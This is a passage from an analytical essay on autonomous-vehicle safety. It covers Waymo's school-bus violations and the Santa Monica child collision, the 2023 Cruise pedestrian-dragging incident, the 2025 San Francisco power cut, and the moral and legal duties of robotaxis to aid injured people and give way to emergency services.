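This is surprising given the table. Austin alone had recorded 19 violations by about the time the update was finished, and only four more by late January. If NHTSA counted all of these, it must know of at least about 20 incidents after the update, many more than the districts had made public by then. The agency has not yet determined what caused them. In the January event, the vehicle drove on because of a wrong answer, so at least one incident had a cause other than the recalled fault.

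At the company level, the recall may have been a failure of action. Waymo had found a fault and decided to correct it, but its vehicles kept passing buses.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026". A citation requires a camera on the bus, a report from the district and a decision by the police, so violations could have occurred without one. Schools were also closed for much of the summer. Even so, the statement is fairly strong evidence of improvement. Austin's count rose by three in the seven weeks before 23 January, which included the Christmas holidays. At that rate, the city would have recorded about ten more violations in the school weeks between March and November. Recording none would be very unlikely without a real change, provided the cameras kept recording and Waymo kept driving there during school hours. NHTSA can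 find out whether the change was in the software, the remote assistance or the places where the vehicles drive.

### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo vehicle hit a child within two blocks of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during drop-off. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, and other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby.

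The NTSB's preliminary account, as summarised by Land Line, differs slightly. The girl got out of the last of five vehicles queuing at a stop sign and crossed quickly between it and the vehicle ahead. The robotaxi, travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h), braked and hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries and did not need to be taken to hospital by ambulance.

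In its defence, Waymo said that its technology detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, and that the vehicle braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. Citing its own peer-reviewed model, the company said a fully attentive human driver "in this same situation" would have hit her at about 14 mph. The difference matters to the child because an impact at 6 mph carries less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph.

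Waymo did not specify in its statement whether the modelled driver also approached at 17 mph. The modelled driver probably did, since the company's published reference model responds to a conflict that has already begun. The reported speeds are also consistent with this. If both drivers approached at 17 mph and braked at 8 m/s², a human who began braking about a quarter of a second after the robotaxi would have hit the girl at 14 mph. The comparison would then leave out how fast a careful driver would have been going.

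A rough calculation shows how much the approach speed matters. At 8 m/s², slowing from 17 mph (7.6 m/s) to 6 mph (2.7 m/s) takes

$$\frac{7.6^2 - 2.7^2}{2 \times 8} \approx 3.2 \text{ metres}$$

Ignoring reaction time, a car travelling at about 16 mph would have stopped within that distance. So if the robotaxi braked at this rate and she was in the same place, it would have avoided hitting her at a speed only about 1 mph lower.

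The modelled attentive human reacts more slowly than the robotaxi and so needs a larger margin. Suppose the robotaxi took 0.3 seconds to start braking, so that the human took a little under 0.6. The girl would then have appeared about 5.4 metres ahead, and the human would have stopped in time from about 13 mph, which is 4 mph slower than the robotaxi was approaching.

### Reaction speed and approach speed

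NHTSA is investigating whether the vehicle "exercised appropriate caution" close to a school at drop-off time, with young pedestrians around. The agency will examine how the system is designed to behave near schools, including whether it keeps to posted speed limits, and what the vehicle did after the impact. Even if every number in Waymo's comparison is correct, the comparison does not show whether the vehicle was appropriately cautious.

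According to Waymo, the vehicle detected the girl and responded quickly. It is unclear how it responded to the features present before she appeared: the school, the hour, the other children, the crossing guard and the vehicles blocking its view. The software may not have detected some of them, or may have given them too little weight. The vehicle may also have already slowed to 17 mph because of them. Investigators could check by comparing its speed with that of other Waymo vehicles on the same street on Sunday mornings, in similar traffic. If those vehicles also drove at 17 mph, the school run made no difference to this vehicle's speed.

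Even a vehicle that had slowed down might have been going too fast to stop in time. By the earlier calculation for a two-metre gap, a vehicle travelling at 27 km/h can stop for someone who walks out from behind a parked car, but it would have to be travelling at about 9 km/h to stop for someone who runs out. Children often run on their way into school, and people open car doors in the queue outside.

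Slowing down a little outside a school at drop-off time delays a car only slightly, since driving 100 metres at 13 mph instead of 17 takes about four seconds longer. Driving at 9 km/h everywhere would make the fleet useless, but that is a poor argument against slowing down a little near schools.

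## Assistance to people in need: duties and recorded cases

Crash statistics cover people whom a vehicle has hurt, but not those who were already in trouble when it arrived, such as a grandfather who has fallen near a school gate. People might expect a robotaxi to keep out of rescuers' way, to help a person it has hit, and to help a stranger whose injury it did not cause.

### The moral case for each demand

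A robotaxi that blocks an ambulance harms the patient, who would have been better off if the robotaxi had not been on the road. Most moral theories forbid causing harm more strictly than they require giving help. In 1967, the philosopher Philippa Foot described this as the difference between negative duties, such as not injuring people, and positive duties to bring them aid. Keeping out of the way of rescuers is a negative duty, so the case for it doesn't depend on how much a company ought to help people.

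The positive duty to help a person the vehicle has hit is unusually strong and does not depend on fault. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would think badly of him if he felt only what a bystander feels. A robotaxi feels nothing, but there are still reasons for it to help. The collision created the need for help, the company chose to put the vehicle on the road, and late at night there may be no other witness.

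The usual argument for helping strangers comes from Peter Singer, who wrote in 1972 that someone walking past a shallow pond where a child is drowning ought to wade in, even if it means muddying their clothes. The argument depends on the need being great and the sacrifice small, and phoning for help is a smaller sacrifice than muddying one's clothes. But a robotaxi's software may detect only a motionless shape on the pavement, which is weaker evidence of need than the sight of a child drowning.

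### What a vehicle can do, and what it costs

An autonomous vehicle can help an injured person even though it cannot stop bleeding or turn an unconscious person on their side. It can call an ambulance, give an exact location and let remote staff talk to the person through a loudspeaker. If someone is lying in a live lane, the vehicle can also stop at a safe distance with its hazard lights on and shield them from traffic.

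Another objection is that the passenger has not agreed to stop. This has little force when the vehicle has hit someone or is blocking an ambulance, because nobody is entitled to continue a trip at the expense of an injured person. The objection is stronger when the vehicle has neither hit the person in need nor is blocking help. A woman travelling alone at night has reason to fear that someone is faking an injury to make the car stop. Often the vehicle could call for help and drive on, which would not burden her. If the vehicle had to stop to help, remote staff could first check the camera images and speak to her.

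False alarms are a more serious difficulty. Suppose a fleet passes 10,000 people a day who are sitting or lying on the pavement, and ten of them need an ambulance. If the software flags nine of those ten and 2 per cent of everyone else, it produces about 209 alarms a day, of which only about one in 23 is real. If each alarm went straight to the emergency services, crews would make about 200 unnecessary trips a day and would wake some people sleeping rough every night.

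Staff can check the alarms before making any calls. At 30 seconds each, checking 209 alarms a day takes less than two hours. If the staff dismiss 95 per cent of the false alarms and wrongly dismiss one real one, they make 18 calls, eight of them for people who need an ambulance. These figures are invented, but they suggest that false alarms are a reason to have somebody check the images rather than to ignore everyone on the pavement.

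### What the law requires of human drivers

California's Vehicle Code requires a driver involved in a crash that injures someone else to stop immediately, whoever was at fault. Under section 20003, the driver must also give reasonable assistance. This includes arranging transport to a doctor or hospital if the injured person clearly needs treatment or asks to go. Other American states have similar laws for drivers, but most do not otherwise require people to help strangers. In Vermont, however, anyone who knows that someone is exposed to grave physical harm must give reasonable assistance if they can do so safely, though the maximum fine for refusing is $100.

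Article 31 of the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which the United States has not joined, requires a driver involved in an accident to stop and try to keep the site safe. If the accident has injured or killed anyone, the driver must notify the police and normally wait for them. The convention leaves the duty to assist injured people to national law.

German law goes further, because Section 323c of the Criminal Code applies to everyone, including people who had nothing to do with the accident. They must give necessary help that others can reasonably expect of them, particularly where helping would not put them in considerable danger or make them neglect other important duties. The maximum penalty is a year in prison. Since 2017, the section has also covered people who obstruct someone giving help. A driver who sees the grandfather lying alone and drives on may be committing a crime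 in Berlin, but would not be in Los Angeles.

### Who bears the duties when nobody is driving

These laws assume a driver who can get out of the car. American states have adapted them in different ways. A 2017 Texas law requires "the automated motor vehicle or any human operator" to comply with the rules on what to do after a crash, including giving aid. A vehicle cannot pay a fine, so a prosecutor would still need to find a person or company to hold responsible.

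Florida excuses a fully autonomous vehicle from the duty to give information and aid if its owner, or someone acting for the owner, promptly reports the crash to the police. It also excuses a vehicle that is capable of alerting the police itself. Accepting a report in place of first aid makes sense for a vehicle that cannot physically give first aid, but the second exemption requires only the capability, so a vehicle could qualify without sending an alert.

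In Germany, a vehicle with an autonomous driving function must have a technical supervisor, a person who can deactivate it or approve manoeuvres from a distance. If the vehicle puts itself into a minimal-risk condition, usually by stopping, the supervisor must contact its passengers without delay and start any measures needed for traffic safety. The rule does not mention injured people outside the vehicle, though section 323c could apply to a supervisor who learns of one. Britain plans to license operators of vehicles with no responsible person on board. According to *Automated vehicles*, these operators will have general responsibility for problems that arise during a journey. The government could make calling an ambulance a condition of the licence.

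The German duty to rescue has a gap when applied to robotaxis, because only people who know that someone needs help can be punished for not helping. If the software drives past the grandfather and no employee looks at the images, nobody has knowingly failed to help him. A company could therefore reduce its staff's legal exposure by never checking the images. Requiring the operator to look for injured people would close the gap, at least for people the vehicle has hit.

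Remote staff are the obvious choice to call emergency services, since they have a telephone and can see the scene through the vehicle's cameras. But a staff member who handles many vehicles may assume that a bystander or colleague has already called. A workable rule would be for staff to call after any collision with a person unless somebody at the scene confirms that help is on its way.

### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

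The best-documented failure to help a person after a collision involved Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors. Cruise commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with a California regulator. Koopman (2024) combines the reports' timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* and recommends assuming that both present the company as favourably as possible.

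At 9:29 p.m. in San Francisco, a woman crossing against the signal stopped one lane over from the lane of an empty Cruise robotaxi. A Nissan hit her at about 35 km/h, and its driver fled. The impact threw her in front of the robotaxi, which hit her at about 30 km/h and ran over her with its left front wheel.

Cruise and its critics disagree about whether the robotaxi could have avoided hitting the woman. Exponent calculated that braking when she landed in the robotaxi's lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact, would have prevented contact, but that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman points to the seconds before she landed there, when the software had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision but checked only whether either of them would get in the robotaxi's way.

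The robotaxi stopped 1.8 seconds after hitting her. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software then determined whether to stay stopped or pull over out of traffic, depending on factors such as who was involved and where the impact was. Pulling over is often sensible, because a car stopped in a lane at night can cause a second crash or hold up an ambulance.

The software had an inaccurate position for the woman, partly because the vehicle's body blocked the lidar's view of her. It classified the frontal collision as a side impact, after which its rules required it to pull over. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the robotaxi set off again with her underneath. It was already in the outermost lane, where the rule would have allowed it to stay, but its map had the lane's edge in the wrong place. Cruise describes the map error as a contributing factor and not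 a leading cause.

The robotaxi dragged her about 20 feet (six metres) at up to 12 km/h. It could have continued for as much as 100 feet, and it stopped early only by luck. According to Luu's notes on the investigation, one wheel was spinning against her leg and turning at a different speed from the others. The software mistook this for a failed sensor and stopped the vehicle.

### A sound rule and a missing fact

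Exponent found that after a collision, the software treated everything except vehicles as a possible pedestrian, so its failure to keep classifying the woman as a person did not cause the dragging. The software lacked her location, although a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. It briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them.

Pulling over might have been reasonable after the collision the software registered, a glancing impact that left the person beside the car, but the person was under the car, which made it one of the worst things the vehicle could do. Changing the planner's weights would not have helped unless the software also accounted for the possibility that its model of the scene was wrong.

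It could have allowed for this quite simply. Let $p$ be the chance that someone is under the vehicle, $H$ the harm of moving if so, and $c$ the expected harm of standing in the lane for another minute. Staying still is better when

$$pH > c$$

If dragging someone is 1,000 times as bad as the risk from waiting, the vehicle should wait whenever the chance that someone is underneath is above one in 1,000. The chance is surely higher than that just after the vehicle has run over something that may be a person. Exponent acknowledged that an attentive human driver would have known an impact had occurred and would have investigated before driving on. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that waiting for remote confirmation before moving would have prevented the dragging.

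Remote staff in Arizona connected to the vehicle within five seconds of the impact, while it was still moving. One operator later told a Cruise interviewer that they saw the woman flung onto the bonnet and heard bumps, and another remembered the vehicle already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not interview either operator. Fortune (2024) reports that the investigation could not establish exactly what the remote team saw, so Koopman's view that the team seemed to know about the dragging almost at once is plausible but unproven.

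Their failure to call for help is clearer. A bystander called emergency services about two minutes after the collision, and Koopman finds no indication that Cruise or its contractors ever did. Firefighters told the remote staff through the vehicle to keep it still, then freed the woman with heavy rescue tools. Twenty minutes after the collision, Cruise's incident team classified it as minor. Police cited the Nissan's driver under the California law that requires drivers to stop after an injury crash. The robotaxi had no driver to call an ambulance, and nobody at Cruise seems to have considered it their job.

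In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles to update the part that detects collisions. It said that a vehicle with the update would have remained stationary on 2 October. Cruise estimated that without the update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet driving two million miles a week, as Waymo's did two years later, would have one every five to 50 weeks. The recall report does not mention any rule to wait for remote staff after hitting a person, or about when those staff should call an ambulance.

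Koopman suspects that earlier criticism of Cruise vehicles for blocking traffic may have influenced the decision to make them pull over so quickly. If so, an attempt to avoid obstructing people made the vehicle worse at helping someone it had hit. To reduce the conflict between these aims, a vehicle that has just hit a person should stay still until somebody has checked underneath. In other cases, it should clear the lane.

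### Fire crews and ambulances

The criticism was deserved. By August 2023, the San Francisco Fire Department had recorded more than 50 cases that year of driverless cars interfering with its work. In January, firefighters broke a Cruise vehicle's window to stop the car from driving over their hoses. Driving over a hose can cut off the water and endanger firefighters and anyone still inside the building. But because it hurts nobody directly, a hose is easy to overlook when listing features that bear on human welfare.

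In another report, the Fire Department said that two stationary Cruise vehicles delayed an ambulance on 14 August 2023, and that the patient later died. Cruise replied that one vehicle soon drove away and that its video showed that the ambulance had room to pass the other. The dispute is partly about what counts as obstruction. Even with room to pass, an ambulance may be delayed if its driver cannot tell whether the robotaxi is about to move.

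A few days later, a Cruise robotaxi and a fire engine collided, injuring the robotaxi's passenger. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then asked Cruise to scale back its operations. The Fire Department's count doesn't include the emergency scenes that the cars passed without trouble, so it can't be used to calculate a rate. It probably also misses some incidents, since crews at a fire have more urgent work than reporting them.

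### The power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. Fortune (2025) describes videos of Waymo vehicles stopping at dark traffic lights, some in the middle of the intersection, forcing other cars to swerve around them.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's vehicles treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops but sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation first. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some added to the congestion while they waited. Waymo does not report how many. If one crossing in 100 had blocked an intersection, there would have been about 70 blockages.

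The backlog grew because requests arrived faster than agents could answer them. Suppose ten agents each take 20 seconds to answer a request, so they can answer 30 a minute. On an ordinary day, 15 requests arrive each minute and nobody waits long. If a power cut raises this to 50, the queue grows by 20 vehicles a minute. After ten minutes, 200 vehicles are waiting, and the last will wait nearly seven minutes. Requesting help in uncertain situations is a good rule for one vehicle, but it works badly when the same problem causes hundreds to request help.

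The vehicles also blocked each other. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, notes that staff might have to move some robotaxis before they could free others. This is hard if the software and remote staff handle each vehicle separately.

Waymo paused its service, told its vehicles to pull over and park, and brought them back to depots in waves. It has since begun sending them information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but it replaces a human check with a decision by the software when traffic is more chaotic than usual. The vehicles will still need to detect pedestrians who step out because the crossing signal is dark.

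The power cut also disrupted mobile networks. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) suggests that hundreds of stalled robotaxis could get in the way during an earthquake, flood or fire. A vehicle that has lost contact with its remote staff needs to be able to move out of the way by itself, because a disaster can cut the connection when open roads are most needed.

### Instructions from police and firefighters

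A firefighter can shout or wave to get a human driver to move, but she needs to know how to communicate with a robotaxi. Waymo says it had trained more than 25,000 first responders by the time of the power cut. Training helps, but it shifts some of the work of avoiding obstruction from the vehicle to the first responders it might obstruct.

California's Assembly Bill 1777, which lawmakers passed in 2024 to take effect in July 2026, puts more of this work on companies. They must provide a dedicated telephone line for emergency officials and a two-way voice link in each vehicle. Police can issue a notice to the company when one of its vehicles breaks a traffic law. When officials send an electronic message marking an area to avoid, the company has two minutes to direct its vehicles to leave the area or stay out of it. This rule would help at a planned road closure or a large fire, but a vehicle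 driving towards a fire hose has to respond within seconds.

Britain proposed wording for the UN guidance document that accompanies the new rules on automated driving. The wording concerns instructions from "road safety agents", who include police officers and others who direct traffic. According to GlobalAutoRegs, under the proposal a driving system must have strategies for detecting and responding to such instructions. Examples include pulling over, giving way, stopping after a collision, moving out of the way, avoiding a particular road and not overtaking. Agents might give them through lights, sirens, audio messages or written signs.

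Instead of building every response into the driving system, manufacturers could rely on remote staff, let the agent drive the vehicle, or have the system hand control to a human if one is standing by. This is sensible because a person may find a police officer's improvised gesture easier to interpret than software would. But remote intervention can fail in conditions like those of the San Francisco power cut, so a safety case that relies on it should include a test with the network down.

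The eighth of Britain's draft principles requires vehicles to interact safely with emergency services, including by detecting and responding safely to instructions from them and from other authorised officials. This covers the vehicle that blocks an ambulance and the firefighters' request to keep the Cruise vehicle still. The principle applies only once emergency services are involved, so it does not cover the two minutes in which nobody from Cruise called them. A vehicle could therefore satisfy it without ever summoning emergency services for someone in need.

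"Responding safely" also leaves some room for judgment. Suppose an officer waves a robotaxi forward while a child is still crossing in front of it. A careful human driver would wait and point to the child. The vehicle should wait too, but if it has no way to show that it has detected the signal, the officer may conclude that it has broken down.

### Summoning help for a stranger

After the Santa Monica collision, Waymo said that it had called 911 for the girl its vehicle hit. Companies' crash reports to NHTSA are unlikely to show calls for strangers their vehicles did not injure, because a company files a report only when its vehicle has been in a crash. If a remote agent noticed the grandfather on the pavement and sent an ambulance, the reports would not include the call, nor would they include cases in which vehicles drove past someone in need. An operator could publish both its calls for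 strangers and the results of tests in which an actor lies on the pavement.

Since 2018, new car models in the European Union have had to include eCall, which automatically dials the emergency number after a severe crash. The system is mainly meant for the car's occupants, and hitting a pedestrian may not jolt the car enough to trigger it. An occupant can also press a button to report someone else's accident, but this is not possible when a robotaxi is empty.

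The Cruise collision shows how small the difference can be between a stranger in need and someone the vehicle has hit. Until the robotaxi hit her, the woman was a stranger whom another driver's Nissan had hit 2.9 seconds earlier, and the robotaxi's cameras had recorded that first impact. If she had landed on the far side of the Nissan, the robotaxi would not have touched her. A passing human driver would probably have stopped and called an ambulance. The robotaxi might have driven on without alerting anyone, because its software stopped tracking her reliably less than a second after the Nissan hit her and the robotaxi itself would not have crashed.
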